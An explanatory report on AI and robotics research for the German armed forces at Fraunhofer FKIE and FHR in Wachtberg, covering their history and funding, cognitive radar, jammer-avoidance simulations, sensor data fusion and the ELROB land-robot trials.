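# Military AI research at Fraunhofer FKIE and FHR in Wachtberg

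## What are FKIE and FHR, and who do they work for?

Fraunhofer FKIE and Fraunhofer FHR are two German research institutes in Wachtberg, a municipality near Bonn. Both have worked for the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, for decades. FKIE, the Institute for Communication, Information Processing and Ergonomics, studies how military information is handled after a sensor has collected it, including the radio links that carry it, the software that combines it with other reports, and the screens and controls through which people use it. FHR, the Institute for High Frequency Physics and Radar Techniques, develops radars and their signal processing. Researchers at both institutes use artificial intelligence (AI) to extract more information from sensor data.

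FKIE and FHR belong to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a non-profit organisation for applied research founded in 1949. It had 75 institutes and more than 30,000 employees in 2025, according to its annual report, *Innovations for People and Markets*. The institutes keep separate accounts but are not legal entities, so when a ministry hires FKIE, its contract is legally with Fraunhofer. FKIE and FHR together form Fraunhofer's largest defence location, according to *Hanselka*, FKIE's account of a visit by Fraunhofer's president, Holger Hanselka.

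### From the Cold War to Fraunhofer

FHR is the older institute. Its founders registered a Society for the Promotion of Astrophysical Research in 1955, and the society's radar institute began work in Remagen on 1 January 1957. It moved to Wachtberg in 1963. Fraunhofer FHR's *History of the Institute* gives the original purpose as the scientific observation of outer space. Peter Knott, one of FHR's two directors, told Jürgen Dickmann in *Interview with Prof. Peter Knott* that the institute began as a Cold War project to develop early warning against medium-range ballistic missiles. The two accounts are compatible, because a radar that can follow a satellite can also follow a missile.

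FKIE had a military purpose from the start. In 1962 the Federal Ministry of Defence decided to set up an independent institute for the use of electronics and computers in weapon systems, which led to the campus in the Wachtberg village of Werthhoven. Fraunhofer FKIE's *60 years of military science research* traces the institute's history through three predecessors, abbreviated FFM, FAT and IFE. The astrophysics society took the name Research Society for Applied Natural Sciences (FGAN) in 1975 and became the umbrella organisation for both institutes.

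By 2007 FGAN had about 500 employees in three institutes, the third being a centre for optronics and pattern recognition in Ettlingen. That January the German Science Council, which advises the federal and state governments on research policy, recommended moving all three into Fraunhofer. According to CORDIS's *German Science Council recommends integration of FGAN into the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft*, the council's main complaint was that the institutes had too little contact with the rest of the scientific community. The council wanted universities to share in appointing the directors, scientists to do more teaching, and the institutes to build up research programmes with outside funding. Fraunhofer took over FGAN on 17 August 2009.

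Wolfgang Koch, FKIE's chief scientist, told Dickmann in a second interview that the institute had grown from around 80 employees to more than 650 over the last decades. Some of that growth came from Fraunhofer INT in Euskirchen, which Fraunhofer's board decided in April 2024 to merge into FKIE. INT had spent 50 years advising the defence ministry on technology trends and studying the effects of nuclear and electromagnetic radiation on equipment. Koch also counts a new defence technology hub in Saxony as part of this growth. FKIE presented its Leipzig site there in April 2026.

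### The institutes today

FKIE now has eleven departments. They cover sensor data fusion (combining uncertain data from several sources into one estimate), communication systems, command-and-control software, mobile robots, several kinds of cyber security, and the design of systems around their human users. Two further departments, for technology foresight and for radiation effects, continue INT's work. The institute has sites in Wachtberg, Bonn, Euskirchen, Aachen, Leipzig and Mittweida.

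FKIE has had two directors since 15 August 2026, when Christoph Igel joined Peter Martini, who remains executive director. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Christoph Igel Joins Fraunhofer FKIE’s Institute Management* (2026) describes Igel as a behavioural scientist and computer scientist who came to FKIE in 2022, became deputy director in 2024 and ran the merger with INT. Before joining FKIE, he was founding head of the Cyberagentur, a federal agency that funds cyber security research under the oversight of the defence and interior ministries.

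FHR is smaller, with more than 400 employees and an annual budget of around €48 million, according to Fraunhofer FHR's *Radar and Sensor Technologies for Demanding Applications*. All its sites are in Wachtberg, with the main one in Werthhoven and two more in the village of Villip. Knott has led it jointly with Dirk Heberling since 2016. Fraunhofer FHR's *Annual Report 2023* lists three sections of the institute, which work on multifunctional radar, observing objects in space, and industrial systems. The space section includes the large TIRA radar and the newer GESTRA.

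Both institutes do civil as well as military work. FHR has developed radar components for car suppliers and uses radar to sort black plastics for recycling. FKIE leads a project on software for the people who monitor shipping traffic, and it works for fire services and police. Accounts of how much weight civil work carries at FKIE vary somewhat by speaker and date. In Fraunhofer FKIE's *Gemeinsam in die Zukunft* (2024), the announcement of the INT merger, Martini stressed the institute's large civil contract business and his wish to expand it. In a later statement from the institute, Igel, then still deputy director, called FKIE "a defence institute through and through". Koch says FKIE has "again" become strongly defence-oriented, at the latest since Russia's attack on Ukraine.

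### How much of the money comes from the defence ministry?

The ministry funded FKIE entirely until 2009, so FKIE clearly worked for the ministry. The public figures are not enough to determine who either institute works for today.

Base funding, which isn't tied to a specific contract, normally makes up at most a third of a Fraunhofer institute's budget. The institute has to win the rest from companies and public funders. For most institutes, the federal research ministry and the states provide the base funding in a ratio of 90 to 10. The defence ministry funds defence research separately. According to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Finances*, it gave seven institutes €93 million in base funding and €69 million for projects in 2025. The total of €162 million was between 4 and 5 percent of Fraunhofer's total volume of €3.6 billion.

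Fraunhofer publishes this only as one sum for the seven institutes, and FHR's profile gives a total budget without the ministry's part, so any percentage for FKIE or FHR would be a guess. About 57 percent of the sum was base funding, so this defence work depends less on winning contracts than most Fraunhofer research does.

Fraunhofer's defence research still depends on the federal budget. Both parts of the defence ministry's funding fell in 2025, by a combined €16 million, after a marked rise the year before. In August 2024, Fraunhofer had registered a lobbying effort against cuts to research money in the defence budget. The entry, Lobbyregister's *Haushaltsgesetz 2025* (2024), states that Fraunhofer institutes depend very heavily on winning these funds.

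### From a demonstrator to the troops

The institutes do not equip the Bundeswehr themselves. Knott told Dickmann that selling radars to carmakers as a supplier would contradict FHR's statutes as a non-profit. FHR develops technologies, demonstrators and prototypes, hands them to industry, and earns licence income from patents and software. It does build small series, some of them for steelworks. According to a release on the German science news service idw, a speaker presenting the defence ministry's cyber plans some years ago described FKIE's role similarly, as a link between new technology and its use by the arms industry.

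Employees who leave FKIE take some of its knowledge to industry. Koch said they go mainly to Rheinmetall, Hensoldt and Rohde & Schwarz, three German defence companies that are also FKIE's cooperation partners.

A working demonstrator needs official approval before it can become a product in service. Approval is hard to get for software that learned its behaviour from examples, because an authority can't trace each output back to a rule that an engineer wrote. Koch told Dickmann that developers have to plan for certification from the outset, and that one major German drone programme failed because its developers had not done so. He proposes extending the usual engineering standards to the training data, so that a developer can show where the data came from, who is responsible for it and how it was protected against tampering.

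FKIE has two agreements directly with its users. The first is with the Army Headquarters. Lieutenant General Alfons Mais signed it as chief of the German Army, and Martini said the aim was to "massively upscale" an existing collaboration. It starts with six topics. Fraunhofer FKIE's *The German army is facing huge challenges* names two of them, applied AI and manned-unmanned teaming (the joint operation of crewed units and uncrewed vehicles or aircraft). The army's development office coordinates the work.

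The agreement with the navy dates from May 2023, and in 2026 the partners extended it indefinitely. It covers digitalisation, AI and unmanned systems. The navy wants AI to help keep track of what is happening at sea, and it wants uncrewed craft for missions that are too dangerous for a crew. This agreement offers a route to practical testing, because the partners take new systems to exercises. Fraunhofer FKIE mentions the naval exercise PARMA and two NATO exercises, one of which, REPMUS, exists to try out uncrewed maritime systems. Neither announcement contains a budget, a timetable or a list of what FKIE must deliver, so they are better evidence of what the services want than of what they have received.

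FKIE staff also take part in NATO research. NATO's Science and Technology Organization forms groups of specialists from member states to work on one problem for a few years, and each country pays for its own people. FKIE's website lists three such groups. IST-193 deals with edge computing, which means processing data close to the troops instead of in a distant data centre. The other two, SET-337 and HFM-322, belong to NATO's panels for sensors and electronics and for human factors and medicine. In groups like these, FKIE's researchers can talk to military colleagues about work they might not publish openly.

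### Secrecy

Koch told Dickmann that the ministry regularly asks FKIE how classified topics can still serve as doctoral research. He answers that much of the underlying work is general enough to publish, such as methods for processing sensor data or choosing where to point a sensor next. He considers publication essential, partly because cooperation with NATO partners requires some openness.

The ministry makes its own selection. It publishes a yearly volume of research articles, and Alexander Schott, its chief technology officer, wrote in the foreword to the German Federal Ministry of Defence's *Military Scientific Research Annual Report 2024* that the volume is not exhaustive and that the choice of topics was made with care "in order to protect our achievements". Members of parliament run into the same wall. When they asked with whom the ministry's own research establishments had cooperated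 in 2019 and 2020, the government put the list under the lowest German secrecy grade. A paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, notes that only authorised readers can see it, in the parliament's secretariat. (Those establishments are separate from Fraunhofer, but the case gives an idea of how little it takes for a document to disappear from view.)

Outsiders can check only some of the institutes' work. A mathematician can check a tracking method that FKIE researchers have published, and spectators can watch robots succeed or get stuck at ELROB, the European trial for land robots that FKIE helps to run. But outsiders can't see detection rates against real military targets, the recordings used to train a classifier, or the Bundeswehr's verdict after a test. Much of the public information on how the forces use the work comes from the institutes' press offices, which have little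 reason to report failures.

### Some terms

**AI** has a broad meaning in Wachtberg. Koch calls it applied mathematics and includes two different kinds of methods. In a model-based method, people write down what they know. A program that tracks an aircraft, for example, can contain equations for how aircraft move and for how large the radar's errors usually are. A learned method extracts its rules from examples, as when a neural network sorts radar images after training on thousands of labelled ones. FKIE combines both. Koch's rule of thumb is to use expert knowledge wherever someone can state it precisely, and to use learning where physical models reach their limits, as with "electronic noses" that identify chemicals. Military training data are scarce, which is another reason to prefer calculation where it is possible. An FKIE system that "uses AI" may therefore have learned nothing from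 data.

**Automation** means that a machine carries out a task in a way its designers fixed in advance, as when a robot follows a list of coordinates. **Autonomy** means that a machine chooses its own actions to pursue a goal people have set, in situations nobody spelled out beforehand. A robot that finds its own way around a fallen tree has some autonomy. The difference is one of degree and applies to individual functions, so a vehicle may steer itself while a soldier controls its weapon by hand.

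A **situation picture** is a continuously updated account of what is where, compiled from sensors and reports for a commander. Koch traces FKIE's work back to an early version of this task, networking several radars to produce one common picture of the airspace and options for acting on it.

The last set of terms describes a person's role when a machine can use force. Suppose a radar detects a small drone approaching a military camp defended by a computerized gun. With a human **in the loop**, the gun fires only if an operator decides to fire. With a human **on the loop**, the gun fires by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. With the human **out of the loop**, nobody can intervene once the system is running. These terms describe who can act, but not how much time or understanding that person has, so an operator is on the loop whether they have three seconds or three minutes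 to call off a shot.

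## How do the institutes use AI to detect objects and build a situation picture?

The time an operator has to stop a weapon depends partly on how early a sensor detects the approaching object and how quickly software identifies it. Detection and identification begin with FHR's radars.

### From fixed pulses to cognitive radar

A conventional radar transmits a radio pulse and measures how long the echo takes to return. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. If the echo arrives after 100 microseconds, the signal has travelled 30 km there and back, so the object is 15 km away. The radar calculates the object's speed from the Doppler effect, the change in frequency caused by motion towards or away from the radar. At a transmission frequency of 10 gigahertz, an object approaching at 30 metres per second raises the frequency of the echo by 2,000 hertz.

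A long radar pulse puts more energy on a distant object. A chirp, a pulse whose frequency sweeps across a band, makes it easier to tell neighbouring objects apart. With a sweep of 3 gigahertz, a radar can separate two objects whose distances differ by about 5 cm. The radar must split its time between searching for new objects and following known ones.

Ender and Brüggenwirth of FHR wrote in *Cognitive Radar* (2015) that most radars choose their next transmission largely independently of past echoes. Experienced operators partly compensate by changing settings by hand. A cognitive radar adjusts its transmissions automatically, in a loop. The receiver processes an echo, software updates its estimate of the scene, and the transmitter uses that estimate to select the next waveform. The next echo shows whether the choice helped. Bats and dolphins similarly adjust their calls to the distance of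 their prey.

Radars have long adapted their receivers to the signals they pick up, and Ender and Brüggenwirth acknowledged that there was no settled boundary between traditional and cognitive radar. A cognitive radar doesn't have to use machine learning, since software can also calculate the best waveform from a physical model.

### FHR's three-layer model

FHR's design follows Jens Rasmussen's 1983 model of human performance. It has three layers, which are all active at the same time.

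The **skill-based** layer corresponds to human reflexes. When an aircraft's radar searches for a moving vehicle, the ground also reflects the signal, and these unwanted echoes, called clutter, can hide the vehicle. Existing radars estimate the clutter and filter it out of the received signal. Ender and Brüggenwirth proposed adapting the transmitted signal as well. Their antenna has several sections, each with its own waveform, and the software stores a set of waveform combinations. It scores each combination by how well it would reveal a vehicle at every direction and speed, given the clutter just measured, and the radar transmits the one with the highest score. If the radar is already tracking a vehicle, the score gives more weight to the places where the vehicle is likely to be next.

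The **rule-based** layer handles routine reactions. Once the software has recognised a situation, it applies a stored rule. Ender and Brüggenwirth simulated a radar that had to pick out the class 1 targets among 100,000 targets of three classes. It could observe each target up to five times, in either of two modes. In low-resolution mode, it classified 90 percent of both class 1 and class 2 targets as class 1, so this mode was useful only for excluding class 3. In high-resolution mode, it classified 75 percent of class 1 targets, 15 percent of class 2 and 10 percent of class 3 as class 1.

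The software used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, to combine the looks. If the three classes are equally common, a low-resolution report of "class 1" gives classes 1 and 2 a probability of 47 percent each. If a high-resolution look then gives the same report, class 1 rises to 82 percent and class 2 falls to 16. The researchers calculated in advance which mode to use after each possible series of reports, counting a missed class 1 target as twice as bad as a false alarm. Choosing modes this way led to lower penalties than using either mode alone or switching at random. But the simulation assumed that the error rates of both modes were known and did not account for the extra time that a high-resolution look might need.

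The radar also has to prioritize tasks when several need the antenna at once. Fraunhofer FHR's *CROWN* describes an EU project that produced a demonstrator running radar, electronic warfare and communications through a single antenna. FHR developed the software that divides the antenna's resources among these three functions.

The **knowledge-based** layer plans for situations that no stored rule covers. Fraunhofer FHR's *A short chirp* gives the example of a reconnaissance map that still has gaps. The software turns the gaps into goals, decides in which order to map them, and selects a suitable signal for each from a library. This layer is the most flexible and needs the most computing. FHR wants such a radar to relieve operators of decisions it calls "low-level", including the choice between surveillance, silent operation and active jamming. Calling that choice low-level understates its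 importance, because a radar that stops being silent also gives away its position.

### Learning to avoid a jammer

A jammer hides a radar's echoes in noise by transmitting on the frequencies the radar uses. In its December 2025 newsletter, Fraunhofer FHR (2025) presented a project on AI that prevents interference from opposing units. The newsletter contains only a headline and one sentence about the project, with no learning method, test set-up or results, so it is not evidence that the AI has worked against a jammer on real hardware.

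Six years earlier, the FHR researchers Ak and Brüggenwirth had described one possible method in *Avoiding Jammers* (2019). They simulated a radar and a jammer that shared five or nine frequency channels. The jammer occupied one channel at a time and hopped to the next according to fixed probabilities, which the radar didn't know. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives.

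The simulated radar first listened without transmitting. In each time slot it predicted the jammer's channel and received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Over 300,000 time slots, a neural network learned how much reward to expect from each prediction. The radar could then transmit on channels with a low expected reward, because the jammer was unlikely to use them next.

Ak and Brüggenwirth tested two ways for a radar to avoid a jammer that hops between channels. The radar either avoids the jammer's most likely next channel and picks at random from the rest, or always takes the jammer's least likely channel. Both strategies did better than random hopping, and the second worked best. For example, if the jammer has a 50 percent chance of hopping to one of five channels, a 15 percent chance for each of three others and a 5 percent chance for the last, a radar that hops at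 random will meet it 20 percent of the time. The first strategy lowers this to 12.5 percent and the second to 5 percent.

The benefit of learning shrinks as the jammer becomes less predictable, and a radar can't learn anything useful about a jammer that hops completely at random. The researchers measured unpredictability on a scale that reaches 1 for random hopping. Below about 0.77, a five-channel radar that learned to avoid only the jammer's most-used channel did better than a nine-channel radar that hopped at random.

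However, this jammer was an easy opponent because it behaved the same way for much longer than the radar needed for training and never reacted to the radar. A real jammer could detect the radar's new channel and follow it, or jam several channels at once. It could also learn that the radar tends to pick the channel least likely to be jammed.

### Tests with real radars

Reinforcement learning has since worked on real radars, though for tracking rather than countering jamming. In *Experimental Demonstration of Optimized Single Target Tracking with Reinforcement Learning*, Oechslin and Barth (2025) added it to a test network of several radars controlled by a central computer. The software adjusted the radars' settings in real time while they followed a single target. In two scenarios with different environments and goals, the researchers reported more accurate tracking and better use of the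 radars' resources. They describe the experiment as the first of its kind with a radar network.

Roland Oechslin works for armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office, and Kilian Barth for FHR. Their experiment is probably part of a German-Swiss project on cognitive radar, because the project's plan includes an almost identical test. According to armasuisse's *Germany and Switzerland strengthen their cooperative partnership* (2023), the two countries' procurement agencies signed the agreement for the four-year project in summer 2023. The project has five work packages. One experiment adapts existing learning algorithms to a radar network, and another runs them in real time on a network that armasuisse already had. The partners also study how electronic warfare could counter a radar that keeps changing its signal, which should be a harder test than a jammer with a fixed pattern. They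 plan to finish with a report, which would be due in 2027. When the project began, armasuisse wrote that many questions about the effectiveness of such radars were still unanswered.

### Recognising drones and satellites

FHR's Peter Knott told Dickmann that the real challenge with drones is detecting, classifying and tracking swarms of 20 or 30 at the same time. He said this requires intelligent signal processing and the analysis of micro-Doppler signatures, the small frequency shifts caused by moving parts such as rotors.

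The body of a hovering drone is still, so its echo has no Doppler shift. If the drone's rotor blades are 12 cm long and turn 100 times a second, their tips move at about 75 metres per second. At a radar frequency of 10 gigahertz, this spreads part of the echo by up to 5,000 hertz in both directions. A bird of the same size produces a different pattern because its wings beat much more slowly. A neural network can learn from labelled recordings to distinguish such patterns.

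In a swarm, the patterns of neighbouring drones overlap, so the radar first has to separate the drones by distance, direction or speed. Knott said that classifying a 30 cm drone takes centimetre-level resolution, which FHR can "easily" achieve at 100 gigahertz and above. Such high frequencies leave more room for a wide frequency sweep, but air and rain also weaken the signal more, which reduces the range. According to Fraunhofer FHR's *Defense*, the institute's methods substantially reduce false alarms. *Defense* gives no rates, and users would also need to know how many real drones the radar misses to judge the improvement. Knott also warned of small ground vehicles that serve as "mines on wheels", which sensors have so far hardly detected.

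Fraunhofer FHR's *Cognitive Radar and Classification* explains that, for aircraft, vehicles and ships, FHR compares the radar signature of an unknown object with those in a reference database. Military users call software that detects and classifies objects in this way "automatic target recognition". The method requires a database entry for the object, which is a problem with drones because a workshop can change a design within days.

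FHR also tracks satellites and space debris for the Bundeswehr and the European Space Agency, using its tracking and imaging radar, TIRA. The radar produces images detailed enough to help analysts assess what a satellite can do. Knott calls TIRA the most powerful radar system in Europe.

### How FKIE combines sensor data

Fraunhofer FKIE is a research partner of the navy for AI and digitalisation. One radar is rarely enough for a situation picture. A ship, for example, may receive reports from its own radar, its cameras and other vessels. Sensor data fusion merges the reports about each object.

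Suppose two sensors measure the distance to the same boat. Sensor A reads 1,000 m with a standard deviation of 10 m, which means that about two thirds of its readings fall within 10 m of the truth. Sensor B reads 1,030 m with a standard deviation of 20 m. The standard method weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, the square of the standard deviation. The weights are 1/100 and 1/400, so A counts four times as much as B:

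(4 × 1,000 m + 1 × 1,030 m) / 5 = 1,006 m

The result has a variance of 1 / (1/100 + 1/400) = 80, or a standard deviation of about 8.9 m. Including the poorer sensor's measurement therefore makes the estimate more precise than using A alone.

The calculation is correct only if both readings come from the same boat. Errors of this size would produce a gap of 30 m or more about 18 percent of the time, so the readings could plausibly come from one boat, but two boats 30 m apart would explain them just as well. Fusion software therefore also compares speed, direction and type before it merges two reports. This is harder when the objects are drones in a tight swarm.

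The errors of the two readings also have to be independent. A command post might receive A's reading directly, and then again from a ship that has passed it on without naming the source. If the software treats the copy as a new measurement, an error specialists call data incest, it calculates 1,003 m with a standard deviation of 6.7 m. The true standard deviation is about 9.2 m, so the estimate has become slightly worse while the situation picture shows it as considerably better. Because the calculated margin of error is too small, the software may also reject a later, correct reading as implausible.

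Networks make this more likely, because each participant forwards estimates that already contain the others' data. One remedy is to label every report with its origin, so that the software can recognise copies. Another is a more cautious formula, covariance intersection, which assumes that two reports may share errors. In this example it would keep A's reading and its 10 m, which loses the benefit of the second sensor but avoids false confidence. FKIE's Wolfgang Koch told Dickmann that networked systems should minimise redundancy, which would also reduce the number of copies.

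### Physical models and learned ones

The boat example illustrates Koch's case for hybrid AI, which combines physical models with learned ones. When engineers know how large each sensor's errors are, they can prove that inverse-variance weighting gives the smallest variance of any weighted average. A neural network would need many examples to learn the same weighting and could still get unusual cases wrong. Nobody can write such a simple formula for the radar echo of every drone at every angle, so it makes sense to learn the echoes from recordings. The learned classifier can then pass its result to the fusion software as a probability, as the two radar modes did in FHR's simulation.

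Koch's argument is strong as long as the physical model is right. But a formula can fail too, for example when a jammer or bad weather makes a sensor's errors much larger than specified. A hybrid system can also fail at the link between its parts. If a classifier assigns 99 percent certainty to its results but is right 80 percent of the time, the situation picture will be overconfident even if the mathematics is correct.

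Computing power is less of an obstacle. Koch said that carmakers often simplify their tracking algorithms to run on cheap hardware, while military systems can usually include better sensors and more complex fusion.

### Scarce and ageing data

Training data are harder to obtain, because a classifier needs recordings from many angles and in different weather, and opponents won't make their newest drones available for measurement. Fraunhofer FHR's *Key Technologies for High-Performance Radar and Sensor Systems* describes how the institute combines real measurements with large amounts of simulated data. FHR collects the measurements using its own test ranges, a light aircraft and drones. Simulation can fill gaps cheaply, for instance by showing a drone from an unrecorded angle. But it includes only the effects its programmers thought of, and FHR says that synthetic data alone can't match the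 realism of its measurements.

Learned models also go out of date. A classifier trained on the rotor patterns of last year's drones may perform poorly on newer ones. Koch therefore considers continuous retraining and careful data management essential. FHR is working towards sensors that receive new functions through software updates without hardware changes, which would also make it easier to install a retrained classifier. But each update changes the system that the authorities approved.

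### Dependence on foreign suppliers

To retrain a model, users need access to the model and its data, which a foreign supplier may not give them. Koch told Dickmann that a commission of experts, led by a general from the defence ministry, had spent a year studying AI sovereignty in defence. By his account, the commission found that full sovereignty was "barely achievable" because hardly anyone except the United States and China has the resources. It recommended aiming for partial sovereignty in selected critical areas.

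Koch judges sovereignty by whether the armed forces understand how the algorithms work, control the data behind them, and can maintain and update the systems without outside help. He gave generative AI for mission planning as an example of the risk, since the forces could end up using a system whose internal logic and data history they can't inspect. FKIE's fusion methods meet these criteria fairly well because its own researchers can write down and check the mathematics.

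Shortly after the US election of 2024, deliveries of some components for GESTRA, FHR's newer space surveillance radar, stopped indefinitely. Until then, no one had considered these parts critical. Knott said it remained unclear whether administrative delays or politics were to blame. FHR can look for other suppliers, but a part with slightly different properties often forces engineers to redesign the entire circuit. Knott also complained about higher prices due to tariffs and about American companies that serve their own military first.

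About 15 years ago, Knott helped the European Defence Agency draw up lists of critical components that Europe should be able to produce on its own. They included transistors for radio transmitters, powerful processors and FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture). According to Knott, Europe still hasn't closed these gaps, although he now sees some progress through funding such as the European Chips Act. These gaps matter especially for cognitive radar, which has to adapt its signal in real time. FHR built its laboratory system for this, LabRadOR, on FPGAs.

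## How well do military robots work with soldiers in field conditions?

FKIE wants uncrewed vehicles to do more of the scouting, carry more of the supplies and bring back more of the wounded, all under the direction of soldiers. Armed forces call this manned-unmanned teaming, and it is one of the topics of FKIE's agreement with the army. In a project called PAA, for example, FKIE developed a system in which ground robots and drones help soldiers scout dangerous areas.

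Operators usually steer military robots by remote control. This keeps the operator out of danger, but each robot takes up one soldier's attention. Complex tasks are also very difficult to carry out reliably this way, according to *Cognitive Mobile Systems*, the profile of Fraunhofer FKIE's robotics department. The department wants one person to supervise several robots, so it develops software that models a robot's surroundings in 3D and plans a path through them. When an operator still has to take the controls, for instance to pick something up with a gripper arm, the software helps with part of the movement.

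FKIE's ergonomics researchers test operator controls on miniature vehicles and drones before anyone has to send full-size trucks into the field, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *Unmanned platforms for interaction development*. *Blicksteuerung mit unbemannten Plattformen*, also from FKIE, describes a gaze-control project in which software detects objects in a ground robot's camera image and the operator selects and classifies them.

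### What operators want to automate

The Bundeswehr controls its drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats from separate stations with very different interfaces. Its procurement office, BAAINBw, commissioned FKIE to work out how operators could control several of them through one interface. FKIE's *NIMBUS* summarises the study, which ran from 2024 to 2025.

In an online survey by FKIE, 20 army and air force operators reported that land and air units already work together on many types of mission, but much less often with naval, cyber or space units. They were neutral about their current control stations. They wanted more automation, above all for navigation, provided they could follow what the automation was doing. Based on their answers, FKIE assigned most of the navigation to the machine and control of the payload and its effects to a person. A reconnaissance drone would fly its own route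 while the operator aims the camera. On an armed drone, the operator would also control the weapon.

In the second year, FKIE built a demonstrator around a fictional mission to protect C-Lion1, a communications cable in the Baltic Sea. The air force looks for suspicious ships with a Heron drone, and the navy sends uncrewed boats and a remotely operated underwater vehicle. The operator follows the mission on a 27-inch touchscreen and puts on a headset to steer the underwater vehicle. The headset shows the situation picture on a floating panel. Without it, an operator concentrating on the cable could easily lose track of the rest of the mission.

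Nobody knows yet whether this reduces an operator's workload. The survey recorded opinions, and it included no one from the navy, whose vehicles make up most of the scenario. FKIE lists tests of workload, usability and situation awareness as a possible next step. It has developed a framework for such tests, TISA, which relies on operators' own reports of their trust, involvement and situation awareness. That is a weakness, because an operator who has overlooked a boat may still feel well informed. Testers could catch this by pausing the mission and asking the operator where each vehicle is.

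FKIE is also designing decision support for civilian operators. In September 2026 it began LEAS-PRO with a meeting of the project partners in Hamburg. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Press* describes the planned demonstrator as an ergonomic, AI-based system for vessel-traffic centres, whose staff monitor ports and waterways. Such a system might point out two ships on converging courses and let the operator decide whether to radio them. The project is too new to have results.

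### How ELROB tests robots

There is more field evidence on the robots themselves. FKIE has organised the European Land Robot Trial (ELROB) since 2006, now every two years. Frank Schneider, deputy head of FKIE's robotics department, founded the trial. He told Kolb in *ELROB is undoubtedly the hub of unmanned military land robotics in Europe* (2026) that the idea came from a NATO working group he had set up, which recommended such an event to the German army's command staff.

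The army's development office and BAAINBw help prepare the trial scenarios, according to *ELROB 2026* (2026), Fraunhofer FKIE's review of the latest trial. Members of the NATO research group RTG-206 meet at the event, and FKIE works their findings and proposed standards into the rules.

*Concept & Rules* (2025), ELROB's draft rules for 2026, makes it hard to rehearse a run. Teams can't inspect the course, although they can request sensor recordings from the area, and they receive the map and waypoints only at the start. The organisers move obstacles between runs, so one team may find a dead end where the previous team had a clear path. An operator sits at a control station without a full view of the course. A technical assistant walks with the robot and carries the emergency stop, but the operator and assistant can communicate only through the officials. Officials can abort a run if the robot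 makes no progress for more than five minutes.

Each team chooses one of three modes. With remote control, the operator can steer at any time. In supervised autonomy, the robot drives itself while the operator watches and can take over. ELROB calls this "man-in-the-loop", but by the usual definition the operator is on the loop. In full autonomy, the operator isn't allowed to watch unless the robot signals a problem it can't solve.

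The judges measure how long people have to help the robots. If an operator watches the video for all 30 minutes of a run and steers for three of them, the judges count three minutes of interaction in supervised mode, plus any time spent handling data. In full autonomy, they would count the watching too. They also record the distance covered, emergency stops, and correct and false detections. The draft rules contain no formula for combining these measurements. The robotics expert Henrik Christensen chairs the panel that picks the winners, and Schneider is a member.

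### The five tasks

In the **convoy** task, at least two vehicles, only one of them crewed, have to reach a destination. Each should be able to carry 1,500 kg, according to armasuisse's *European Land Robot Trial (ELROB) 2026* (2026). The vehicles must visit a series of points in order and cope with gaps in satellite reception, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *Field trials for the elite of European military robotics*. Because of these gaps, an uncrewed truck can't just follow a list of coordinates.

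For **reconnaissance**, a robot has about 45 minutes to map rough terrain, possibly through smoke, and to find and photograph markers. ELROB's *Reconnoitring of a non-urban environment* (2025) also requires a photorealistic map showing the robot's path and the position of each marker to within 5 m. The markers are hazard plates like those on chemical tankers, and the rules describe them as easily detectable. A robot that finds them all has shown that it can search an area systematically, but it might still miss a camouflaged soldier.

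The transport task, known as "mule", is the closest to teamwork with a soldier on foot. In ELROB's *Transport* (2025), a vehicle able to carry at least 150 kg follows a human guide for about 300 m between two camps. It must then drive back by itself and shuttle between the camps as often as it can in about half an hour. The organisers may block the route it has just learned, so it can't rely on replaying its recorded path. A team whose robot can't follow a person may enter the destination as a coordinate, but this incurs a significant penalty.

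**Casualty rescue** combines driving with handling a heavy, limp object. ELROB's *Search and retrieval of human casualties in outdoor environments* (2025) requires the robot to find a dummy 50 to 75 m away and drag, push or lift it back within about 30 minutes. The dummy is 170 cm long, weighs 70 kg and has a strap for pulling. A real casualty may have no such strap, and dragging could make an injury worse.

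FKIE's review calls the last task "detection and disposal" of unexploded ordnance, but ELROB's *Reconnaissance of unexploded remnants of war* (2025) covers only finding the objects and explicitly excludes firing and demolition. The robots search a building, parked vehicles and an open space where metal or plastic objects may lie above or below the ground. Covering the whole assigned area is a core requirement because a missed device can kill someone.

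### Thun, June 2026

A record 21 teams took part in ELROB in Thun, Switzerland, from 15 to 19 June 2026. According to the results, InterRoC won the convoy task, Telerob won casualty rescue, ELP & Roboverse won reconnaissance, and Diehl Defence won the mule task with its Ziesel vehicle. The results list no winner for ordnance. RSL received an award for scientific innovation.

The jury noted substantial progress in automation and good approaches to navigation and detection. But many robots had serious difficulties, especially in woodland, narrow passages and around moving obstacles. Fraunhofer FKIE doesn't break these failures down by cause. Woodland is hard because leaves weaken satellite signals, one group of trees looks much like another, and a laser scanner can mistake tall grass for a solid obstacle. In a narrow passage, a position error of half a metre can get a vehicle stuck. A moving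 obstacle makes a planned path obsolete while the robot is following it.

Schneider considers the vehicles mature, but concluded that no combination of vehicle, software and user interface fully met all the requirements. He also said the systems' use of AI was not ready for the front line.

Some teams had more basic problems. *ELROB 2026* (The Community Practitioner, 2026), a visitor's account, reports that team ROSAS lost a motor driver, the electronics that power a motor, before its mule run. Half the team drove to Stuttgart overnight for a replacement, and the robot completed most of its task. The author missed the mule runs and relied on the teams' accounts of them. The Canadian student team Capra lost radio contact during casualty rescue and continued with equipment borrowed from ELP & Roboverse.

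Fraunhofer FKIE announced in *Europe's robotics elite will meet in Thun in 2026* that all scenarios would focus on combining ground robots with drones for the first time, because either alone is often ineffective. The review afterwards instead described the focus as navigation and autonomy, and reported no results for such combinations.

### Have the robots improved since 2024?

Seventeen teams competed at the previous trial, in Trier, with mixed results. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Seventeen international teams deliver impressive performance in the European Land Robot Trial* (2024) reports only modest advances in the mule task. The jury saw the most progress in convoys, where one team mastered a very demanding course. In reconnaissance and casualty rescue, the teams did solid work by remote control. One remote-controlled robot brought two dummies out of a dark tunnel in 22 minutes but did not win.

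FKIE thus judged automation more favourably in 2026, but it is impossible to say by how much. ELROB promises in its rules to publish all measurements, which would show whether operators had to intervene less often, but its results pages for 2024 and 2026 list only the winners. InterRoC, ELP & Roboverse and Diehl Defence won their tasks in both years, which shows that they outperformed the other teams but not how well they performed in absolute terms.

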